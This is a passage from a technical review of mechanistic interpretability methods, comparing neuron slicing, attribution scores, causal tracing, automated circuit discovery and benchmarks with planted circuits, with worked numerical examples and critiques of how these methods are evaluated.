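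The overlap needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Two random slices that each keep a share p of a layer have an expected Jaccard index of about p/(2 − p), or 0.11 when p is 20%. If only 40% of the layer is active and both slices contain only active neurons, the expected index rises to 0.33, so an overlap of 0.3 would not be a concern.

NNSlicer includes a neuron whether its total contribution is positive or negative, so comparing its slices resembles the comparison that ignores signs, in which integrated gradients did badly. Critical decision paths contain only positive relevance, so a neuron drops out if its relevance turns negative. Comparing the signed scores as well as the slices would distinguish a sign flip from other changes.

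Passing this check is weak evidence, since a slicer that picked neurons at random would also pass. Passing the randomisation check, as Khakzar and colleagues' pixel maps did, is even weaker evidence, because that check tests the maps more directly than the choice of neurons.

### Neuron scores in language models

Arora, Acharya and colleagues recently ran a broad comparison of these scores on language models. One set of experiments used the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, counting a neuron at each token position as a separate unit, on four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. Each prompt had a partner with a different answer. They ranked the neurons, left the top ones unchanged, and gave all the others their activations from the partner prompt, a form of resample ablation.

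They report the area under the faithfulness curve, with slice size on a linear scale, and compactness. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the sliced model still prefers the original answer to the partner's, averaged over slice sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small slices count for more. The table shows their results averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Area, all eight tasks | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic |
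|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1.49 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP (layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers) | 1.63 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Learned mask with a penalty on size | 4.76 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 6.22 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka attribution, trained mostly on small slices | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

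The random order has a compactness near 0 instead of one half because the replaced activations push the model towards the partner's answer.

All the scores easily beat a random order, so they carry information about which neurons matter. Integrated gradients and activation × gradient score the same on area, but integrated gradients finds much better small slices for arithmetic. When the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, activation × gradient scored 0.02 on all four arithmetic tasks, the same as chance, while integrated gradients scored between 0.47 and 0.52. The weak and strong methods' rankings differed mainly on the feed-forward blocks.

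Arora, Acharya and colleagues propose Matryoshka attribution, which gives each neuron a score and improves the scores by training. Each training step picks a slice size at random, turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to that size, and blends each neuron's activation with the one from the partner prompt according to its weight. It then adjusts the scores to keep the original answer. They prove that the first step, in its simplest form, gives a weighted version of integrated gradients, so the remaining steps correct an attribution score.

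The correction helps little for small slices. Even the version trained mostly on small slices beats integrated gradients by only 0.01 on agreement and 0.02 on arithmetic, although its training objective is very close to the test.

Its lead on area is much larger but harder to interpret. A slice that matched the full model at every size would have an area of about 1, so a score of 6.22 means that the sliced models favoured the right answer, on average, about six times as strongly as the full model did. The search has probably found neurons that push towards the answer and left out those that push against it. That may be suitable for steering a model, but explaining how the model reached its answer also requires the omitted neurons.

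## Slicing compared with causal tracing and circuit discovery

Attribution methods score neurons without changing the network, so researchers need a separate experiment to check the scores. Another family of methods uses experiments to decide which parts matter, by replacing some activations and measuring how the output changes. The basic operation is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Causal tracing does this at one place in the network at a time, while circuit discovery does it to many connections in turn until only a subgraph remains.

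### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a language model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, should continue with "Seattle". Their method uses three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, feed the model the prompt and save every hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token after one layer.
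2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of those numbers, so the model will probably lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer put back the hidden state from the clean run. Let the later layers compute from it as usual.

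If P is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

The indirect effect divided by the total effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring one hidden state recovers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this share as a percentage.

Suppose that P is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring the hidden state recovers half of the gap. Dividing 0.45 by 0.80 would give 56%, which overstates the recovery because P was already 0.10 in the corrupted run.

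Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer can return. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens needs 480 restored runs. Meng and colleagues averaged the maps over 1,000 facts. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the hidden state at layer 15 for the last subject token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. At the same token, restoring only what the feed-forward layers add recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

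These shares do not add up to 100%, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 therefore also restores what earlier layers added at that token. If information passes unchanged through layers 10, 15 and 20, restoring any one of those states could recover the whole gap, for a total of 300%. A high share means that the information passes through that state, though the network may have computed it earlier.

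To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state while holding the later feed-forward layers at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers hardly changed. So the middle feed-forward layers have to process the restored information before the answer can return. Holding the attention layers fixed instead produced no such pattern.

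Causal tracing resembles a keeping test on a very small slice, except that later neurons can react to the restored activation. It shares the keeping test's weakness. If corruption sets both neurons of the earlier max network to 0, restoring either one recovers the full output. In the min network, restoring only one recovers nothing, although the output needs both. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one finds each neuron of the min network but misses both neurons of the max network.

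### Testing one connection at a time

A causal trace doesn't identify which earlier component supplied the information at a place or which later one used it. Path patching does, by replacing an activation only where one particular component reads it. Suppose attention head i writes to the running total, and feed-forward block j reads from it. The experimenter subtracts i's output from the total that j reads and adds i's output on another prompt instead, while every other component still reads the original total. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of the connection as

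m(original run) − m(run with that connection replaced).

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, which searches for circuits by repeated patching. Researchers had been doing this search by hand. They chose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it, and decided how finely to divide the network. They then patched one part after another, discarding whatever made no difference. ACDC automates only the patching step.

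It needs a second set of prompts that lack the behaviour. For example, in the earlier task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the first year in the altered prompts ends in 01, which gives the model no reason to avoid particular numbers. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the altered prompts and save all the activations.
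2. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and go through its components from the output back to the input.
3. For each connection into a component, replace what it carries with the value from the altered prompt. Connections removed earlier also carry their altered values.
4. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full model's. This number is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.
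5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

ACDC is close to ORBS, the program slicer that works by deleting lines. But ORBS requires identical values, while ACDC allows a small change at every step, and the changes can accumulate. With a threshold τ of 0.05, ACDC would accept ten removals that each add 0.04 to the divergence, for a total of 0.4. ORBS also repeats its pass until it can delete nothing more, whereas ACDC makes one pass, so it may keep a connection that later removals make unnecessary. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order of the tests changed the results.

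On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the handmade circuit. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the handmade circuit's connections.

On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from other inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it patched in zeros. Miller and colleagues later explained this difference for one of the two, the program that tracks the proportion of "x", by pointing out that the two kinds of ablation imply different circuits.

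### Estimating the effects with gradients

ACDC runs the model once for each connection that it tests, so GPT-2 small may need about 32,000 forward passes for each batch of prompts. The cost rises steeply with size, since the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each pass also takes longer. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the separate runs by estimating every effect at once:

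estimated change in m = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original prompt) × ∂m/∂a.

The estimate for a connection uses the difference in the output of the component that writes and the gradient at the input of the component that reads. It needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

Like activation × gradient, attribution patching gives wrong estimates when a neuron is saturated. In the earlier example, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), patching a from 2 to 0 lowers S by exactly 1. Attribution patching estimates a change of 0 if it uses the gradient from the original prompt, which is 0, and −2 if it uses the gradient from the altered prompt, which is 1. Averaging the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does, gives −1 but takes more passes.

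Another remedy is to use the estimate only to shortlist neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the neurons that do arithmetic in three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidates in each layer, then actually patched each candidate and kept the 200 with the largest effects. The eight-billion-parameter model has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer, so the shortlist cut the number of actual patches to about a seventh.

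The shortlist ranked neurons by their mean effect over 100 prompts plus one standard deviation. This was meant to favour large and consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation rewards inconsistency. A neuron with an effect of 1 on every prompt scores 1, while a neuron with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.3. Subtracting the standard deviation would have been a better way to favour large and consistent effects.

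### How slicing differs

The table compares these methods with NNSlicer. The last row describes a method for finding circuits of neurons, which comes next.

| Method | Does it change activations to choose the parts? | Contrast | Units | Inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer | No | Average over the training set | Neurons and synapses | One image, or several with their scores added | One forward run and a slow backward phase |
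| Causal tracing | Yes | The same prompt with noise on the subject | A layer's hidden state, attention output or feed-forward output at one token | One prompt at a time, then an average | One forward pass per place |
| ACDC | Yes | Another prompt | Connections, usually between attention heads and feed-forward blocks | A set of prompts | One forward pass per connection |
| Attribution patching on connections | No | Another prompt | Connections | A set of prompts | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
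| Arora and colleagues | No | Another prompt, or zero | Neurons at one token, and their connections | A set of prompts, or one | Two forward passes and one backward pass for neurons, more for connections |

NNSlicer's slices include the connections from the output back to the input, so an engineer can follow them from the "truck" logit to a wheel detector, and from there to the edge detectors that feed it. Causal tracing maps individual locations without the connections between them, so its map could look the same for two networks that connect those locations differently.

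Patching measures the actual effect of changing an activation, including saturation, changes of scale and compensation by later layers. NNSlicer instead selects the inputs that matter separately for each neuron. A neuron ten layers below the output enters the slice through ten such selections, and the method doesn't check their combined effect. If each selection were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

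ACDC has both advantages, since it follows connections and tests them, but it is hard to scale. The Llama model with eight billion parameters has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, which form roughly a hundred billion pairs. That is too many to test each with its own run, so a circuit of single neurons has to start from scores, as a slice does.

The choice of contrast also determines what the result shows. NNSlicer's slice reflects everything unusual about a photograph. Patching between a photograph of a truck and the same photograph with the truck edited into a bus would isolate what separates the two labels, but someone has to make the edited photograph. Contrasting prompts are easier to make, because changing "parents" to "parent" leaves the rest of the text unchanged. This is probably one reason why patching methods have spread mostly through research on language models.

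### Circuits made of neurons

The closest current counterparts to slices are the circuits in Arora and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, whose faithfulness and completeness scores appeared earlier. Researchers had often assumed that a language model's neurons were too tangled to form small circuits, so many trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were needed.

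The size of a circuit depends partly on which numbers are counted as neurons. A feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B expands its input into 14,336 activations, then compresses them into 4,096 outputs. Earlier studies often built circuits from the outputs, but Arora and colleagues used the activations, and their circuits were about a hundred times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on their own meanings. Nothing similar encourages this in the individual outputs.

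They also replaced the way of scoring. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in their experiments and can be imprecise in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, makes one backward pass through a simplified version of the model, in which several quantities stay fixed at their values from the current run:

- the attention weights,
- the number by which each normalisation layer divides,
- the factor by which the activation function scales each neuron's input.

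Fixing these makes most of the model linear, so the scores in each layer add up to the output without averaging over steps. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the prompt and on the paired prompt, multiplied by the gradient from this simplified backward pass. The final tests use the original model.

The four tasks require a verb that agrees with its subject. In the simplest, the model reads "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". In the other three, extra words separate the subject from the verb ("The secretaries near the cars"), the verb belongs inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), or the verb follows a relative clause. For each task, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons, kept the top k, and set the others to their average activations. They counted the same neuron at two tokens as two units. With about 200 units, faithfulness and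 completeness were both nearly perfect on average over the four tasks, and the circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

About 200 units is strikingly few out of several hundred thousand neurons, each counted once per token, but the experiment appears to ablate only the kind of unit under study, so the attention layers kept working. The count also covers only the choice between "are" and "is". A neuron that prepares the model for a verb of any kind scores zero, for the same reason that NNSlicer leaves out steady signals.

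Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than feed-forward outputs when scored against zero instead of a partner prompt. The same was true when those circuits were tested with zero ablation, and in two Gemma 2 models. Scoring without partners matters for slicing because a slice for one photograph has no partner either.

A slice also contains connections, and the circuits were less compact in connections than in neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per example, and removed the weakest connections first. They had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. So a behaviour that runs through a few hundred neurons may still depend on many connections between them, which would make the synapses in a slice much harder to interpret than its neurons.

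Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for the sentences about secretaries and cars. At the subject and the preposition after it, the circuit mostly contained middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last token before the verb, it contained neurons in the last few layers that respond to whether the verb is singular or plural. NNSlicer merges all the positions in an image into one value per neuron, so it would miss this kind of difference between positions.

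They also traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for this single prompt had 257 neurons, after they excluded 12 by hand. They used automatically written descriptions to pick 23 neurons that seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's first choice for five of the six groups, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state. For most questions in a set of 50 like this one, scaling a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

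These interventions support the group labels, but the 23 neurons were the ones with readable descriptions, and the other 234 remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Naganna and colleagues tested their arithmetic neurons in a similar way and added random controls of the same size. They kept only the neurons that ranked highly whether a problem was written as symbols, Python code or a story. For addition and subtraction, roughly 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer performed nearly as well as the full model, and ablating them reduced performance far more than ablating random neurons.

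A high score is easier to get than it looks, though. Their score compares the slice with a model in which every attention head and feed-forward neuron is ablated, but the slice runs with all attention heads and earlier layers intact. Even an empty slice might therefore score above 0. The score also uses the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a slice that gives the right answer a logit of 18 and a wrong one 20 still gets 0.9 before the adjustment for the baseline. The gap between the curves for the chosen and random neurons is better evidence than the height of either curve.

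### Comparing predicted effects with measured ones

Keeping and removing a whole slice tests the set of neurons, but not the individual scores or the links between neurons. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, test the links directly. They study FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing random noise in steps. They replace its feed-forward blocks with transcoders, each trained to reproduce a block's output using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. When the attention weights are also fixed, the influence of earlier features on a chosen feature splits exactly into separate contributions. This gives a graph of weighted connections that traces one feature, such as "cat eyes", back to the earlier features that influence it.

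To predict how much one feature influences another, Mazur and colleagues take the absolute values of the connection weights and scale the weights into each feature so that they sum to about 1. They then multiply the weights along each route between the two features and add the products. If u supplies 0.6 of v's input, v supplies 0.5 of t's, and u also supplies 0.2 of t's directly, the predicted influence of u on t is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5.

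The graph describes the version of the model with transcoders, so its predictions might fail in the original. Testing them in the altered version would prove little, because the graph comes from that version. The check therefore uses the original model:

1. For each graph, take the 30 features with the most influence on the others.
2. Ablate one of them in the original model by subtracting its contribution from the output of its feed-forward block, at the one position where it appears in the graph.
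3. Measure how much the input to each of the other 29 features changes.
4. Repeat for all 30, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs.
5. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

They did this for 86 graphs. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for features in the part of the model that processes the image, with a range of 0.35 to 0.90, and 0.55 for features in the part that processes the text. Ordinary correlations, which give more weight to the few large effects, were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74. So the graphs predict the strongest influences fairly well, but pairs of features with similar predicted effects could differ tenfold or more in their measured effects. An earlier, related test by other researchers on a language model gave an average rank correlation of 0.72.

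The graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they are not a random sample, as Mazur and colleagues point out. Fewer than half of the 870 pairs can be informative, since a feature can't influence an earlier layer, and the analysis drops pairs with no predicted or measured effect. The analysis also lacks a comparison with a simple predictor, such as the ablated feature's activation, which would show how much of the correlation comes from tracing the connections.

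The check also helped with choosing settings. Building a graph takes one backward pass for each feature whose inputs the method traces. On 30 targets, tripling the limit on passes from 500 to 1,500 raised the rank correlation only from 0.658 to 0.691 but roughly doubled the size of the final graph. Mazur and colleagues settled on 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes per graph on a high-end graphics card, including the check.

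A slicing method could use this procedure with little extra computation. For NNSlicer, the experimenter would compute the contribution scores for a photograph, set one neuron at a time to its training average, and record the fall in the "truck" logit. Suppose five neurons have scores of 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and ablating them lowers the logit by 2.0, 2.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The scores put two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, so the rank correlation between the scores and the measured falls is 0.8. Each measurement takes one forward pass, which is negligible compared with the nine minutes NNSlicer takes per image on ResNet18.

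A slicer's check would be stronger if it also sampled neurons with low scores and neurons outside the slice. Mazur and colleagues measured only the most influential features, so they could not find important ones that the graph had missed. Keeping the signs would also help, since NNSlicer distinguishes neurons that support an output from those that oppose it. Redundant neurons would still be a problem, as in any test of one neuron at a time.

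### How patching can mislead

Patching changes the real network, but its results need interpretation too. The best-known problem arises when researchers patch part of a layer's activity that doesn't correspond to individual neurons. They often search for a direction (a fixed combination of neurons) that carries a piece of information, and copy only the activity along it from one run to another. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can have a large effect through a route the network wasn't using.

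Suppose a layer has two neurons, u and v, and the next layer reads only v. On prompt A, u is 2 and v is 0. On prompt B, both are 0. The direction of u is disconnected, because it varies with the prompt but nothing reads it. The direction of v is dormant, because changing it would affect the next layer but it is 0 on both prompts. The output is 0 on both prompts, and copying u, v or the whole layer from A to B doesn't change it.

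Suppose an experimenter patches along the diagonal, halfway between u and v. The difference between the prompts is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to B's activations sets v to 1, which changes the output to 1. The difference in u has therefore changed v. The experimenter might conclude that the diagonal stores the information the network uses, although this layer contributes nothing to the difference between A and B. Under the paper's assumptions, the most effective misleading patch always mixes a disconnected and a dormant direction in equal parts.

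The effect also occurs in trained models. When GPT-2 had to choose between "Mary" and "John", patching one such direction in a feed-forward layer reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer gave a reduction of −8%, apparently a slight increase. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which discusses these figures, notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its site. A mismatch with the full patch is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove an illusion. Checking that the patch is small doesn't help detect one either, since a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two runs. In the example, the patch has a length of about 1.4, compared with 2 for the full difference.

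Wu and colleagues replied that such interventions still allow prediction and control. That doesn't make them evidence of how the model produced its original output.

Slices are made of whole neurons, which rules out this particular illusion. Copying v from prompt A gives it the value 0, which it really had on that prompt. But a slice can produce the same result in another way, as {a, q} did earlier when ablating b activated the inactive neuron q. Comparing each neuron's value under the intervention with its values on the unmodified prompts detects both cases. In the two-neuron layer, v takes the value 1 under the patch, which it has on neither prompt.

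Patching whole neurons can also correct an answer without showing why the model got it wrong. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved as code but failed as plain arithmetic, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run to the failed one. Patching about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while patching the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures mostly came from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

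The experiment supports the claim that the two formats share neurons that carry the answer. But the patch covered the layers from 16 upwards, and from layer 19 a simple linear classifier could read the answer off the last token in more than half of cases. The patch therefore probably copied in an answer the model had already computed, which would correct the output even if the model had gone wrong much earlier, for example by misreading one of the numbers. Restoring activations one layer at a time, starting well below layer 16, would better show where the two runs diverge.

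## Comparing methods where the right answer is known

The keeping and removal tests can be run on the results of slicing, attribution and circuit discovery, since all three produce a set of neurons or connections. But ranking the methods by score would favour those that search for exactly what the tests measure. ACDC deletes a connection only if the output barely changes, and a learned mask is adjusted until the remaining network reproduces the output. NNSlicer never runs a sliced network, so it would probably score lower than both on the keeping test even if its slices contained the right neurons.

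A method can gain a similar advantage by using the same kind of ablation as the test. In the *MIB* benchmark, circuits found by swapping in activations from an altered prompt scored better than circuits found with mean or optimal ablation. The researchers expected this because their test also swaps in activations from altered prompts.

A fairer comparison uses a network in which the experimenter has built the behaviour into known neurons. The experimenter can then score each method on whether it finds those neurons, whatever the method optimises.

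### Counting the planted neurons

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and an experimenter has planted a behaviour in 20 of them. A method returns a slice of 50 neurons that contains 18 of the 20. Two numbers describe the result:

recall = planted neurons in the slice / all planted neurons = 18/20 = 0.90

precision = planted neurons in the slice / all neurons in the slice = 18/50 = 0.36

A random slice of 50 neurons would contain one planted neuron on average, giving a recall of 0.05 and a precision of 0.02. The precision of 0.36 is close to the maximum of 0.40 for a slice of 50, since there are only 20 planted neurons to find.

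Now suppose another method returns 20 neurons, 14 of them planted. Its recall and precision are both 0.70, so it has lower recall but higher precision than the first method, and neither is clearly better. If both methods had to return slices of the same size, recall and precision would always rank them the same way, because both measures would depend only on the number of planted neurons found.

Many comparisons avoid choosing a slice size by scoring the whole ranking with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen planted neuron ranks above a randomly chosen unplanted one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.5. When planted neurons are rare, AUROC can be high even if the top of the ranking is poor. If a method ranked 50 of the 980 unplanted neurons first and all 20 planted ones next, its AUROC would be 930/980, or 0.95, but its slice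 of 50 would contain no planted neurons.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

One way to know the right answer is to write the network's algorithm by hand. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which part of the transformer carries out each step. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from programs like these.

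Compiled transformers are useful for exposing broken methods but poor for ranking working ones. Miller and colleagues' three algorithms all got a perfect score once the ablations matched, so the test could not distinguish them. Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same neurons. *Tracr* acknowledges that its models are limited in realism and predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

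### Training a network to follow a given circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with a known circuit whose weights still came from training. They start with a compiled program and a new transformer that has more attention heads than the program needs. They assign each component of the program to an attention head or feed-forward block of the transformer, and leave the others unassigned. Training then combines three goals:

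1. Take two inputs. In both the program and the transformer, replace one assigned component's activation with its value on the second input. Train the transformer to give the same output as the program.
2. Replace an unassigned component's activation in the same way, and train the transformer to leave its output unchanged.
3. Run the transformer normally, and train it to give the right answer.

They added the second goal to an earlier method. Without it, the transformer could do part of the computation outside the planted circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component carries that value, while two unassigned components carry 5x and −5x. The last two cancel, so the output is right, and replacing the assigned component has the right effect. But replacing either of the others changes the output, so the planted circuit leaves out components that matter. With the earlier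 method, components outside the circuit often did affect the output.

The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". For the later networks, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random half of the unassigned components at once, to discourage the transformer from learning backups.

They compared five methods on 16 of the networks, by AUROC over connections. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components or connections by gradient descent. ACDC did best overall, and the table compares it with each of the others. The middle column is the chance that ACDC scores higher on a random network than the other method does on another random network, counting ties as half.

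| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both kinds of subnetwork probing. The evidence that it beats the version that works on connections is thin, because comparing five methods takes ten pairwise tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The top three methods are best treated as tied.

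The ranking may also be partly due to how the circuits were planted. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every check. Small gradients would hurt plain attribution patching, which relies on a single gradient, much more than ACDC.

### The right circuit can get a poor ablation score

Gupta and colleagues also ran the keeping test on the planted circuits themselves. In the network whose program tracks the proportion of "x", they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. None of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value, although 84% were within 0.25. On the 14 classification tasks, the planted circuits kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. So a method that found the right circuit in one of these networks could score lower than a method that found a wrong one.

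Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, give evidence that this happens. They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times each on ten InterpBench networks, and cut every circuit to the size of the planted one. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new prompts, while the connections outside it carried values from other prompts. Attribution patching with integrated gradients produced circuits that agreed with the full network 99.7% to 100% of the time on average. The planted circuits agreed 97.3% to 100% of the time, and did not beat the average of the discovered ones on any of the ten networks.

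The 30 runs gave at least 25 different circuits for each network, and at most one of these could be the planted circuit. The others aren't necessarily wrong, because Geng and colleagues count every connection that leaves a planted component as part of the planted circuit, and some of those connections probably do nothing. Several circuits of the same size could therefore contain all the connections that matter, but an agreement score can't distinguish the planted circuit from the others.

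In another experiment, Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others, keeping the size fixed. They compared the altered circuits in pairs, first by the distance between each circuit's output probabilities and the full network's, then by agreement on new prompts. With resample ablation in both tests, the circuit that did better on the first test did worse on the second in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. With zero ablation in the first test only, the range was 8.4% to 70.2%.

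Agreement on new prompts is itself an ablation score, so these figures show how often two ablation scores disagree, not how often either is wrong. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a small change in probability can flip a close answer and a large one can leave a confident answer unchanged. Even so, a ranking of methods is a weak basis for choosing one if it reverses when zeros replace borrowed activations. For this reason, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several measures separately, including overlap with a known circuit and performance under ablation.

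### Injecting a fact into chosen weights

Both kinds of network so far are tiny. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted behaviour in real language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 156 sentences that define things which became well known in 2021, such as a variant of the coronavirus, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they:

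1. took a fresh copy of the model and picked 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons at random,
2. trained only the weights leaving those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence,
3. asked each method to name a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer, and
4. computed the recall.

Of the five methods tested, Hard Concrete and Slimming come from research on shrinking networks, and learn a mask over many neurons together. Zero-Out ablates one neuron at a time. Of the other two, one uses integrated gradients and the other uses the neurons' activations. The two learned masks came first in every setting, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead. Zero-Out and integrated gradients came next and were about equal, followed by activations. All five did far better than random choice.

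When 0.1% of the neurons stored the sentence and each method could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the neurons that stored it in three of the four models. A random selection would find 0.5% of them. Here, a recall of 80% corresponds to a precision of about 16%, and the highest possible precision is 20%.

This is good evidence for learned masks, because the methods had no information about which neurons held the sentence. Hard Concrete searches for a few neurons that keep the model's error on the sentence low, which didn't guarantee that it would find the planted ones. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they take many neurons into account together, while the other methods score each neuron separately.

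However, recall may understate how good the methods are. Training changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation, so a chosen neuron that is almost inactive on the sentence barely changes and stores almost none of the sentence. A method that reasonably leaves out such a neuron still loses recall. This could also explain why picking active neurons works at all in this test, and why recall was higher when fewer neurons had to store the whole sentence.

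Precision would be even harder to interpret. The planted neurons store what is new in the sentence, but the model still uses its old neurons for grammar and for the words it had already learned. A slice that is sufficient for the sentence should include some of these old neurons, but they would count as mistakes in a precision score.

Chang and colleagues then checked whether the ranking held for text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. They didn't know which neurons were responsible for this text, so they used a removal test, switching off the neurons that a method identified for one text and measuring how many of its words the model still predicted correctly. They also measured the damage to the model's recall of other memorised texts. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, with 0.5% of the neurons in each layer switched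 off.

| Method | Change in accuracy on the chosen text | Change in accuracy on other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming | −57.8 points | −6.4 points |
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 |
| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order as in the planted test, although the two tests use different texts and scoring methods. Integrated gradients did the least damage to other texts, so it could be the better choice for deleting one text and nothing else. When Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that Hard Concrete had selected for one address, the model also lost other addresses. They can't tell from a removal test alone whether Hard Concrete selected neurons imprecisely or the model stores related texts in shared neurons.

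### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it is the nearest thing to a common test for these methods. One of its two tracks compares ways of finding circuits, and the other compares ways of finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. The circuit track uses four tasks:

- choosing the right name in sentences about people like Mary and John,
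- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits,
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and
- answering primary-school science questions, in an easy and a hard set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Researchers upload their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on private test prompts.

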